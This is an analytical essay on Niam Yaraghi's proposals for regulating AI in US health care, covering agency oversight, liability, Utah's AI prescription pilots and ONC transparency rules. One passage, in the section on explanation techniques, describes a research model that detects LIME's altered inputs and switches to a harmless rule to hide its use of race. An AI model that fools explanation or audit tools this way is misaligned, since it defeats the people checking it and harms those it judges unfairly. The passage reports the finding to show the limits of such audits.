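# Niam Yaraghi on who should regulate AI in health care, and how

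## Yaraghi's writings and the agencies that oversee medical AI

Niam Yaraghi studies health information technology, meaning the software hospitals and doctors use to keep patients' records, and the rules and business arrangements for sharing them. The University of Miami Business School lists Yaraghi as an associate professor of business technology, and Brookings' profile lists Yaraghi as a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington. According to Yaraghi's CV (2025), Yaraghi received a doctorate in management science from the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2014. Yaraghi joined Brookings that year and moved to Miami in 2020.

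Yaraghi's journal articles range from nursing home ratings to blockchain, but about a third concern the difficulty of sharing patient records between health care providers. A hospital keeps its patients' records in an electronic health record (EHR) system, and a doctor across town who uses a different system often cannot see them. A health information exchange (HIE) is an organization that moves records between separate providers, so that an emergency physician can look up the drugs a family doctor prescribed. AARP's *Health Information Technology* lists fewer medication errors and fewer duplicate tests as the hoped-for benefits. Sharing records also creates a privacy risk, which the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) addresses with rules for providers, insurers and their contractors. Yaraghi has estimated what HIEs save emergency departments, studied whether they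 reduce repeated tests, and reported with Ram Gopal that a tightening of the HIPAA rules reduced data breaches among providers' contractors. Yaraghi's CV also lists consulting for exchanges in Connecticut, western New York and Abu Dhabi. HIEs have a large role in Yaraghi's proposals for AI.

Medical AI takes up a small share of this output. The known record consists of three short texts, all commentary and none a report of new research:

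- *Generative AI in health care* (2024), which Yaraghi wrote alone, appeared first in the journal Health Affairs and then at Brookings on January 8, 2024. It sorts medical tasks by how well they suit AI systems that produce new text or other content.
- Yaraghi, Seixas and Zizi (2024), in *How ONC can strengthen its HTI-1 rule to ensure transparency*, propose changes to a federal rule on disclosure. Health Affairs published the article on June 5, 2024, and Brookings followed on June 26. Azizi Seixas and Ferdinand Zizi work in the health data science department of Miami's medical school.
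- A three-paragraph comment on the federal government's AI Action Plan closes a Brookings collection, *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). Yaraghi wrote only that comment. Another contributor, Ivan Lopez, wrote the collection's more cautious piece on health care.

### Who oversees a medical AI tool

No single American agency is in charge of medical AI. McNair and Price (2022) write in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence* that the law is complex and varies with a system's intended use, its audience and the setting.

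Many hospitals use software to monitor patients for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly. The software calculates a score from each patient's temperature, heart rate and lab results in the electronic health record, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold. The clinician then decides whether to order tests or start antibiotics. Software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient is called clinical decision support.

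The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) matters most at the start of such a tool's life, because it can keep a medical device off the market until someone has reviewed it. Software can count as a device by itself. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk:

- Class I covers low-risk items such as bandages, most of which go on sale without any review.
- Class II covers moderate risk. The maker usually files a 510(k), a submission which shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new type of product with nothing to compare it to can take a separate route, called De Novo.
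- Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do grave harm, such as pacemakers. Their makers normally have to submit clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

The number of AI devices passing through this system is growing fast. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) found 950 on the FDA's public list in August 2024 and over 1,250 by July 2025, most built on predictive models rather than generative AI. By the end of 2025 the total had passed 1,450, including 295 cleared that year, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

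The Regulatory Review reports that fewer than 2 percent of the cleared devices had support from randomized trials, so those authorizations do not each represent a successful clinical trial. Reason Foundation, a free-market group, describes fully regulated devices as "subject to lengthy clinical trials" in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*. That may be true of some high-risk products, but it is not true of the typical AI device, at least if "trial" means a randomized one. The 510(k) route explains much of the difference because it requires a comparison with an older product.

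The FDA's count leaves out a lot of software. In 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals from instruments such as heart monitors. It must work with medical information, whether about the patient or from sources such as treatment guidelines. It must support a health professional rather than advise the patient directly. And it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

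A sepsis alert can have trouble meeting the last condition. A nurse can check a simple rule at the bedside, such as whether temperature and heart rate are above set limits, but a program that combines dozens of variables into one number is much harder to check, and a nurse whose patient is getting worse has little time to try. FDA guidance from 2022 gave sepsis alarm software as an example of a device. Some critics thought the agency's general approach was too strict. *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that treating advanced analytical tools as devices could keep them out of medical record systems, where they can draw on the most data about a patient.

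On January 6, 2026, the FDA moved toward the critics' position by issuing new guidance on clinical decision support and a second document on low-risk wellness products. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, describes the change as looser oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, presented it at a consumer electronics show, and OncoDaily's *What the FDA's New Guidance Signals* quotes him as saying that regulators should "get out of the way" where oversight is not warranted. Goodman and Morgan (2026), both University of Maryland researchers, argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that research has to keep pace with tools that now reach patients under lighter rules.

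Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law and plans to enforce it, but the four conditions that Congress wrote still apply. A sepsis alert that shows its inputs and reasoning probably has a better chance of avoiding review than it had in 2025, while it remains doubtful that an opaque one would avoid it. The policy could also change again without a vote in Congress. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) notes that Makary has since resigned.

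If the FDA does not regulate the alert, the next federal body that might is ONC, which sets standards for health information technology and certifies EHR software (its full name has been ASTP/ONC since 2024). Certification is voluntary, but hospitals without a certified EHR lose Medicare money, so the large vendors all seek it. ONC's HTI-1 rule requires certified software to disclose information about its algorithms, though the office's later HTI-5 proposal would cut back this requirement. The rule therefore covers a sepsis alert that an EHR vendor supplies as part of its certified product, but it has much less effect on one that the hospital built itself or bought from another company. ONC also does not test whether an alert catches sepsis.

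The office currently gives data sharing a higher priority than algorithms. Its head, Thomas Keane, told a Senate committee that the top priority was "fostering greater data liquidity", meaning that records should follow patients from one provider to the next. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the physician Sumant Ranji considered together the HTI-5 proposal, the new FDA guidance, and a federal request for ideas on speeding up the use of AI in clinics. Ranji concluded that the administration wants to minimize barriers to medical AI across the board.

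The Office for Civil Rights, which like the FDA and ONC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, enforces HIPAA. Under HIPAA, it oversees the protection of the records that feed the alert. An outside company that handles those records for the hospital must sign a contract to protect them, and the office can penalize either party for a breach. An alert that misses half of all sepsis cases does not violate HIPAA if the data are kept secure. The office also has a power that applies more directly to the algorithm. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act required providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use traits such as race or sex as inputs, and to reduce the risk of resulting discrimination.

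The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has the strongest financial leverage but has so far barely used it on AI software of this kind. CMS requires hospitals to report how they treat sepsis, which gives them a reason to buy a sepsis alert, but CMS does not approve the alerts. Participation in its recent technology work is optional. CMS's *Health Technology Ecosystem* invites app developers to adopt a shared framework for data, and KFF's *Charting the Way Forward* (2025) counts more than 60 providers, insurers and software companies that made voluntary commitments in July 2025.

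Private accreditation provides some of the missing oversight. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued recommendations on AI in September 2025 with an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI. Individual facilities do most of the work of complying, according to the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). A small rural hospital may struggle to staff a committee to examine its sepsis alert, though a large teaching hospital can.

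The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It could pursue a company that advertised a detection rate without evidence, though it has limited authority over nonprofit organizations, which run a large share of American hospitals. In a February 2024 speech, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, called sensitive health data "simply off limits" for training AI models. The SciTech Lawyer's *Regulator Concerns and the Benefits of AI in Health Care* (2025) objects that this would essentially prohibit AI in health care. Taken literally, it might, since developers have to train a sepsis model on the records of patients who had sepsis. But the speech did not create a rule, and the article itself calls the FTC's approach informal.

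States license the doctors, nurses and hospitals that use the alert, and some have begun to write their own AI laws. A headline in Healthcare Dive's *Artificial intelligence* collection describes states as "ramping up AI regulation". The state laws tend to be narrow. California, for example, requires a notice on certain patient messages written by generative AI, but that requirement does not cover a score that only staff see. State courts hear malpractice suits and can examine any alert, regardless of who built it or its legal category, but only after a patient is harmed and sues.

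An alert that a hospital builds for its own wards gets the least oversight. In practice, the FDA concentrates on products that companies sell, ONC requires disclosures from certified developers, and the FTC looks at commercial claims. The hospital therefore relies largely on its own judgment before first using the alert on patients, within the limits of privacy and civil rights law. In May 2024, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) held a closed workshop where 55 policymakers, clinicians, developers and others discussed gaps in federal policy, including those in clinical decision support. FDA officials have written that understanding how AI performs in use will take an effort "reaching far beyond the FDA", according to RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI*.

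### Which of these bodies Yaraghi addresses

Of these agencies, Yaraghi's texts on medical AI assign work only to ONC. In their article, Yaraghi and colleagues ask ONC to broaden its data standards, ensure that developers explain how their algorithms reach their outputs, supply common definitions and test data, and audit AI tools after hospitals start using them. The January 2024 commentary on generative AI names no federal agency, referring only to policymakers and "regulatory bodies" in general. It mentions malpractice cases when discussing who is responsible for treatment. The 2025 comment cites HIPAA as a model for privacy protection but does not say which office should act.

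None of the three pieces mentions the FDA, but that doesn't show that Yaraghi opposes the agency. The June 2024 article responds to an ONC rule, so it naturally addresses ONC, and much of Yaraghi's earlier work deals with record systems and data exchange, which are part of ONC's work. The CV lists a 2014 subcontract on a policy framework for ONC and a citation in the proposed version of HTI-1. It lists no work on the FDA, but it also leaves out the 2024 commentaries, so it is weak evidence that Yaraghi has done none.

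The choice of addressee still matters because checking how an algorithm performs on real patients is close to what the FDA does, or could do, for software that counts as a device. Yaraghi and colleagues do not discuss how the two agencies would divide the job. The latest of the three texts dates from July 2025, about half a year before the FDA loosened its guidance and ONC proposed to cut back its own disclosure rule. Yaraghi has no known published position on either step.

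## Matching AI to the risk of the task, and who is liable for harm

In his January 2024 Brookings commentary, Yaraghi says doctors and hospitals should start by using generative AI for tasks that come up often and in which a mistake does little damage.

Yaraghi reasons that because a generative model finds patterns in past data, it does well only to the extent that new cases resemble old ones. Almost every clinic asks new patients about their allergies and current drugs, so a model has a great many similar conversations to learn from, whereas there is almost no data on a disease that a few dozen people have. Separately, Yaraghi argues that it is prudent to use such a system where errors have minor consequences. Over time, patients and clinicians who watch the system handle small tasks learn what it can do and come to trust it, while developers can find its faults before it moves on to work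 in which a fault could injure someone.

The first two steps seem sound to me as practical advice would be to most hospital managers, but the third is weaker.

A good record on allergy questions is weak evidence that the same model can recognize a rare cancer because, by Yaraghi's first premise, its performance depends on how many similar cases it has learned from. People who trust the model because of that record could therefore rely on it for tasks where it hasn't been shown to work. Angus, Khera and colleagues, in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, list this kind of overreliance, which researchers call automation bias, among the concerns that make hospitals hesitate to buy clinical AI.

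Yaraghi offers the test as advice about deployment and does not propose writing it into law. Unlike the FDA's three risk classes, which have legal force and sort products, his test sorts tasks, leaves the judgment to the provider, and adds repetition as a criterion. It has no thresholds, so it gives little help when a task suits AI by one criterion but not the other. For example, a sepsis alert repeats the same calculation many times a day, but a missed case can kill the patient. Angus and colleagues mention one such system that spread before any peer-reviewed evaluation and was later found to miss many cases and raise many false alarms.

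### The five uses

Yaraghi applies the test to five kinds of medical work and finds information gathering the best suited to AI. A chatbot can take a patient's history in plain language, retrieve earlier records through an HIE, and check whether the patient has stopped taking an old drug that conflicts with a new one, which gives the doctor a fuller history. Yaraghi considers current systems generally good enough for this. The risk is not always low, though, since a history that omits an allergy could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

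Yaraghi sees more promise in using AI to diagnose common conditions with plenty of data than rare diseases. Yaraghi wrote that relying on ChatGPT and similar systems for diagnosis would be premature, because they had learned only from public data, until providers could train AI on large collections of medical records. Even then, the AI should assist physicians rather than replace them.

Yaraghi thought AI was unlikely to enter treatment in the near future, partly because of liability and patients' lack of trust. Yaraghi also argued that treatment is often highly individual and that AI could not reproduce the nuanced work physicians do beyond "simple medication management".

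Yaraghi favors using AI in both follow-up care and population health, but mostly for reasons other than repetition and risk. Providers have few ways to tell whether patients follow advice at home, but AI could use the data that phones and wearable devices now produce to warn providers when a patient is getting worse. In population health, or managing the care of a whole group of patients, AI could identify those most likely to return to the hospital so that staff can plan extra care for them. Yaraghi cautions that these predictions are less reliable when data on patients' daily lives and social circumstances are missing.

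Classifying home monitoring as low-risk seems questionable, because there may be no nurse nearby to notice a deterioration that the software misses. Yaraghi also does not always distinguish generative AI from older, predictive AI, which is the kind suited to predicting readmissions.

### Diagnosis with general-purpose models

Newer evidence has made part of the verdict on diagnosis outdated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or AI system received a short description of a patient, asked questions, ordered tests that each had a price, and then named a diagnosis. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, got about 79 percent right. When the researchers had it play a panel of doctors with different roles, it got 80 percent and spent much less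 on tests. The 21 physicians averaged 20 percent.

That comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because they had to work without search engines or colleagues, and a family doctor rarely sees cases like these. Still, many of the cases were unusual, the kind Yaraghi expected AI to struggle with most, and o3 was not a specialized medical model.

Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an AI tool used in the care of ordinary patients. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked on the tool with OpenAI. It used the general-purpose model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some with the tool and some without. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors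 where clinicians had the tool. The researchers did not find a significant difference in patients' outcomes.

The Nairobi clinics used AI as Yaraghi recommended, to assist a clinician, but they did not first have to train it on a huge collection of medical records. Yaraghi may have been right about the models available in January 2024, since both studies used later ones. By late 2026 the models in those studies are also old, so the case for waiting is even weaker.

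### Who answers when treatment goes wrong

Yaraghi's legal argument against AI in treatment starts from providers' responsibility for the treatments they give, which requires them to justify their decisions in malpractice cases. Yaraghi thought the law was unlikely to change to shift this responsibility to developers, and that malpractice liability would probably be too great a risk for developers to take on. These are predictions, and Yaraghi did not say that developers should be spared liability or that doctors should pay for harm caused by a faulty algorithm.

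Legal research from the same period broadly supports the description of the law. Neel Guha and Michelle Mello reviewed 803 court cases for Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, some of them outside medicine. They found that patients struggle to sue developers. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability rules to software because it is not a tangible object. Most states also require patients suing a manufacturer to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, which is hard to do without seeing how the model works. For certain devices that the FDA has cleared, federal law blocks injury claims in state courts.

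Suing the physician is not simple either, because the patient has to show that it was unreasonable to follow the model's prediction or to depart from it. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello discusses a hypothetical young man whom a hospital sends home after an algorithm classifies his lab results as healthy. He dies of cardiac arrest six weeks later. The algorithm did not account for the many early cardiac deaths in his family, and the law does not make clear who is to blame.

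Mello adds that hospitals and clinicians may face more liability when a person is in the loop, because the error may involve what that person did with the AI's output. This complicates Yaraghi's advice on diagnosis and 2025 call for a human in the loop. A physician's review may protect the patient, but it can also leave the physician liable for the faults of a tool that someone else designed.

Yaraghi's argument also leaves out contracts. Guha and Mello advise hospitals to negotiate over liability when they license AI tools, and Mello thought hospitals were in a strong bargaining position in 2024 because so many companies wanted to sell to them. Developers can therefore take on part of the cost of liability without any change in malpractice law. A small clinic would probably find it harder than a large hospital system to get such terms.

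Liability can even favor using AI. Guha and Mello point out that older decision support software helped hospitals prevent injuries and malpractice claims, so courts might one day see refusing to use a good tool as a harmful decision.

Yaraghi's prediction has so far held in state legislatures. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts about 20 state bills introduced in 2026 on liability for AI tools, none of which had passed when it was published that summer. One, which has already failed, would have made chatbot providers liable for injuries even if they had acted reasonably. Another would stop AI companies from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. A third would extend malpractice standards to clinicians' negligent or excessive reliance on AI. In Congress, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would impose a duty of care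 on developers and let injured people sue.

The failure of the state liability bills is only modest evidence, since most bills fail. Manatt Health counts 29 new laws from more than 280 AI bills in the first half of the year, or about one in ten. If each of the 20 liability bills independently had that same chance of passing, all of them would fail about one time in nine.

Courts can also shift liability without a new statute, and Guha and Mello expect injury law to adapt to AI as it has to earlier technologies. In May 2026, Pennsylvania tried a different approach and sued Character Technologies for practicing medicine without a license, after one of the company's chatbots allegedly posed as a psychiatrist. No court had ruled against the company when Manatt Health wrote.

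### AI prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, about two years after Yaraghi's commentary, Utah announced that an AI system from the startup Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The state's AI office can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test a product. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor.

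The system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Under the original plan, physicians would approve renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions went to a pharmacy, and review the next 1,000 afterwards. Random checks would follow. The state later tightened the first step by applying the 250-prescription threshold to each group of medications separately. In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

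Prescription renewals fit the repetition half of Yaraghi's test well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls them routine, guideline-based and repetitive. Their risk depends on the drug. Utah has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills that can cause dependence. The state's published notice gives no reason, but both drugs are riskier than a typical blood pressure pill.

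Doctors disagree about how dangerous the program is. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that renewal was not "necessarily a risky or even impressive task", while Robert Steinbrook of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the program a dangerous first step. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight always put patients at risk.

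In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about a later stage, when the AI would act independently.

Renewals are a doubtful counterexample to Yaraghi's forecast, because Yaraghi had distinguished simple medication management from the work AI could not do. An UpDoc product that adjusts patients' medication doses within limits a clinician sets is a doubtful counterexample for the same reason. Manatt Health reports that UpDoc announced FDA clearance for the product in June 2026, the first for software in which patients interact with a large language model.

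Nolla Health's pilot is a clearer counterexample because its AI diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions. It opened to adults in Utah in the fall of 2026, with prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system uses facial images and structured medical information to choose among preapproved creams and other topical treatments. It cannot prescribe pills, and it turns away or refers patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

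ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different schedule. Two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews are weekly in the second, and monthly checks cover at least 10 percent of prescriptions in the third. Under this schedule, physicians and the AI must also agree at least 95 percent of the time before a pilot can leave the first stage.

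Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations, and Deseret News (2026) reports 99 percent agreement for Doctronic. Agreement with clinicians is a reasonable first measure, but it does not show whether patients got better. Mello noted that Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation of Doctronic's system after its launch. The state now says that outside auditors and academic organizations review the decisions of newer pilots such as Nolla's.

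The acne pilot contradicts Yaraghi's forecast about treatment but fits Yaraghi's test of repetition and risk well. Acne is common, the first treatments are fairly standard, and a poor choice will usually cause some irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. The pilot's gradual reduction in review also resembles Yaraghi's advice to build trust before moving to riskier tasks. The forecast went wrong because it treated all treatment as one category, when choosing an acne cream is more like taking a medical history than planning cancer surgery in both repetition and risk.

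Federal law could still be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

The pilots only partly support Yaraghi's position on liability. Each prescription is issued under a human physician's license, so a provider is still responsible for it. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. Companies in the program must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic's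 terms, by contrast, disclaimed liability when Mello wrote about them.

Yaraghi assumed that the developer and the provider would be separate, but Nolla is both. It has accepted a kind of liability that Yaraghi expected developers to avoid, though this was probably easier to do for acne creams than it would be for chemotherapy.

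## What Yaraghi wants federal regulators to require of developers

In their June 2024 article, Yaraghi and colleagues praise HTI-1 as a first step and ask ONC to go further in four ways. In October 2026, however, ONC finalized HTI-5, which ends HTI-1's main AI requirements on December 28, 2026.

### What HTI-1 requires

Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information, which ONC calls source attributes, about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer will maintain it. People usually call such a summary a model card and often compare it to a nutrition label. Developers also have to assess and manage the tool's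 risks.

The rule defines a predictive tool broadly, as any software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation for decision-makers. A sepsis alert trained on past patients' records counts, but an alert set to go off at a certain temperature does not.

HTI-1 applies only to developers of certified software, not to hospitals. Under ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, a certified developer must provide a model card for any predictive tool it supplies as part of its certified product, even if another company built the tool. But if a hospital buys a sepsis model from a startup and connects it to its EHR itself, nobody has to provide a model card. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that this is true even when the model uses the EHR's data and its output appears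 in the EHR. ONC considered requiring the software to show when information on another party's tool was unavailable, but did not finalize that requirement, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A nurse could therefore see two alerts on the same screen without knowing that only one has a model card.

Even so, more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But HTI-1 sets no minimum level of performance, so a developer could comply by disclosing that its alert works badly.

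### Wider data standards

Yaraghi and colleagues first propose that ONC extend its data standards beyond medical records to social, behavioral and environmental information, such as a patient's housing. ONC would set the standards, and developers would build software that follows them. Without a common format, one hospital may record homelessness in a coded field, another in a doctor's typed note, and a third not at all, so a model trained on data from all three will often miss it. Yaraghi and colleagues point to the Gravity Project, which helps develop such standards.

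Better data could prevent errors caused by a model's lack of information about patients' lives outside the clinic, but it would not prevent a hospital from using an accurate prediction badly. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could double-book those slots. Staff double-booked poor and marginalized patients more often than others. Data on housing and transportation might have made the predictions more accurate and this problem worse, though a clinic could have used the same data to offer patients a ride.

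This proposal is the closest of the four to ONC's current plans. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final HTI-5 rule, ONC plans to build future certification around FHIR, a standard that lets programs exchange health data, and to expand the data available through it. ONC lists clinical efficiency, patient-centered care and timely reporting as goals, but does not list fairer algorithms.

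### Explaining how an algorithm reaches its results

Under the second proposal, ONC would either audit algorithms itself or make developers explain how their products reach their results. Yaraghi and colleagues strongly recommend that ONC require developers to use explanation techniques and disclose what they find. The aim is to catch models that rely on race or gender. Such reliance is easy to miss in a deep neural network because its output comes from a huge number of small calculations.

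The article names two techniques, local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) and partial dependence plots. LIME explains a single prediction, while a partial dependence plot describes how a model behaves on average.

Suppose a sepsis model adds 5 percentage points of risk for every ten extra heartbeats per minute in patients under 65, but only 1 point in older patients. A doctor wants to know why a 50-year-old got a high score. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the patient's record, with the heart rate a little higher or the temperature a little lower, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real patient. The equation for this patient should show about 5 points per ten extra heartbeats, and one fitted for an 80-year-old should show about 1.

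To make a partial dependence plot, the developer takes the records of all patients, sets every heart rate to 80, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. The developer then repeats this at 90, 100 and so on. If half the patients are under 65, the plot rises by 3 points for every ten beats per minute, which is wrong for every patient in the hospital. The method can also create impossible patients, such as pregnant men in a plot of how risk depends on pregnancy.

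A more serious weakness of LIME is that developers can design a model to fool it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that used only defendants' race to predict whether they would reoffend. LIME's altered records look different from real ones, so the researchers could program the model to recognize them and switch to a harmless rule. LIME then identified an irrelevant feature, instead of race, as the basis for the model's predictions. Under the proposal, developers would run these tests on their own products.

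An honest developer could also get a result that wrongly suggests an algorithm is unbiased. The California Department of Justice describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used patients' health costs to measure their medical needs. Black patients had less access to care and so tended to cost less, which made the algorithm underestimate how sick they were. Race was not an input, so a plot of how race affected the scores would have shown nothing. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with how sick the patients actually were.

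Explanations may not help clinicians much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from short case descriptions. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. Those explanations highlighted parts of X-rays, so the result may not apply to LIME.

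These techniques can help a developer find a fault, but an explanation that reveals no fault is weak evidence that none exists. A hospital would learn more from results for each group of patients, which the third proposal would require.

### Common definitions and test data

Yaraghi and colleagues complain that HTI-1 does not define fairness, so each developer chooses its own definition and its own test. Two companies can both call their products fair, and a hospital has no way to compare them. They ask ONC to set uniform definitions and testing procedures, require developers to report their results for different groups in a standard format, and invest in shared test data.

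ONC would have to make a difficult choice to write that definition. Two of the measures in the article are sensitivity, the share of true cases that a tool catches, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. A sepsis alert might catch 90 percent of cases and give a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy patients in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If 100 people in the first group have sepsis, the alert produces 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, for a precision of 50 percent. If 50 people in the second group have it, the alert produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, for a precision of 32 percent. The alert is therefore fair if judged by sensitivity but unfair if judged by precision. A developer could raise precision in the second group by setting a higher threshold there, but the alert would then miss more of that group's cases.

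Yaraghi also warns that combining race with gender, sexual orientation and income "quickly creates more than a thousand subgroups". The number depends on how finely ONC divides people. Combining the seven racial and ethnic categories that the federal government adopted in 2024 with three categories for gender, four for sexual orientation and five for income gives 420 subgroups (7 × 3 × 4 × 5). With the 16 household income brackets in a standard Census Bureau table instead of five, the total is 1,344. The claim is reasonable, but it requires either narrow income brackets or another variable, such as age.

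Testing that many groups takes a lot of data. To measure a sensitivity of 90 percent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 138 patients who have the condition (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05²). If 5 percent of patients have it, the tester needs a sample of roughly 2,800 patients for each subgroup.

| Groups tested | Number of groups | Patients needed if groups are equal in size |
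|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 2 | 5,600 |
| Seven racial and ethnic categories | 7 | 20,000 |
| Adding gender | 21 | 59,000 |
| Adding sexual orientation | 84 | 235,000 |
| Adding five income bands | 420 | 1.2 million |
| Using 16 income bands instead | 1,344 | 3.8 million |

Real subgroups vary widely in size, so the samples needed are much larger. For a subgroup that makes up one in 10,000 patients, a random sample would have to include about 28 million people. Even if a tool worked equally well in all 420 subgroups, about 21 of them would show a sensitivity outside the margin of error by chance. Nearly every product would therefore fail under a rule that allowed no such gaps.

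A uniform test therefore can't cover every combination. ONC could instead require results for broad groups and for a few combinations that it chooses in advance because there is a medical reason to expect problems. For the rest, statisticians can estimate performance using data from similar groups, though these estimates depend on assumptions about which groups are similar.

A large shared dataset would help because a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year could test only about seven groups of equal size by itself. Yaraghi and colleagues compare their idea to ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that let computer vision researchers all test their systems on the same data. But medical records are harder to share than pictures because of privacy, and developers could tune their products to do well on a public test.

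Local testing can show whether a tool works in a particular hospital, which a national dataset cannot. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a sepsis alert from Epic, a large EHR company, against records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The alert missed 67 percent of 2,552 sepsis cases. Epic later overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. Local training gives each hospital a somewhat different model, so one national score would not describe them all. Hospitals should probably use a national test to rule out bad products, then run their own test before turning one on.

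The article compares HTI-1 to letting carmakers "define and test their own safety standards". Half of that comparison is wrong, at least in the United States, because carmakers there do certify their own cars and need no federal approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the standards, tests some cars after they are certified, investigates defects and can order recalls. The comparison therefore supports a common definition of fairness and checks on products in use, but it is not an argument against letting developers run the tests. Car safety tests also apply more widely than tests of medical AI, since a car's brakes work much the same way in Miami and Detroit but a sepsis alert may not.

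### Audits after deployment

The fourth proposal would make developers state the conditions under which their algorithms are reliable. ONC would then audit the algorithms for accuracy and fairness after deployment. Yaraghi asks ONC to "continue" such audits, but HTI-1 created no federal audits of a tool's accuracy on real patients.

These audits are meant to catch models that work well in testing but fail on patients who differ from those in the training data. Yaraghi and colleagues give the example of a clinic using a model on adolescents that was trained on adults to predict opioid dependency. They offer no data, but the worry is plausible. Such a model might rely heavily on past prescriptions and diagnoses. A 15-year-old has few of either, so the model could give a low risk score just because the record is short.

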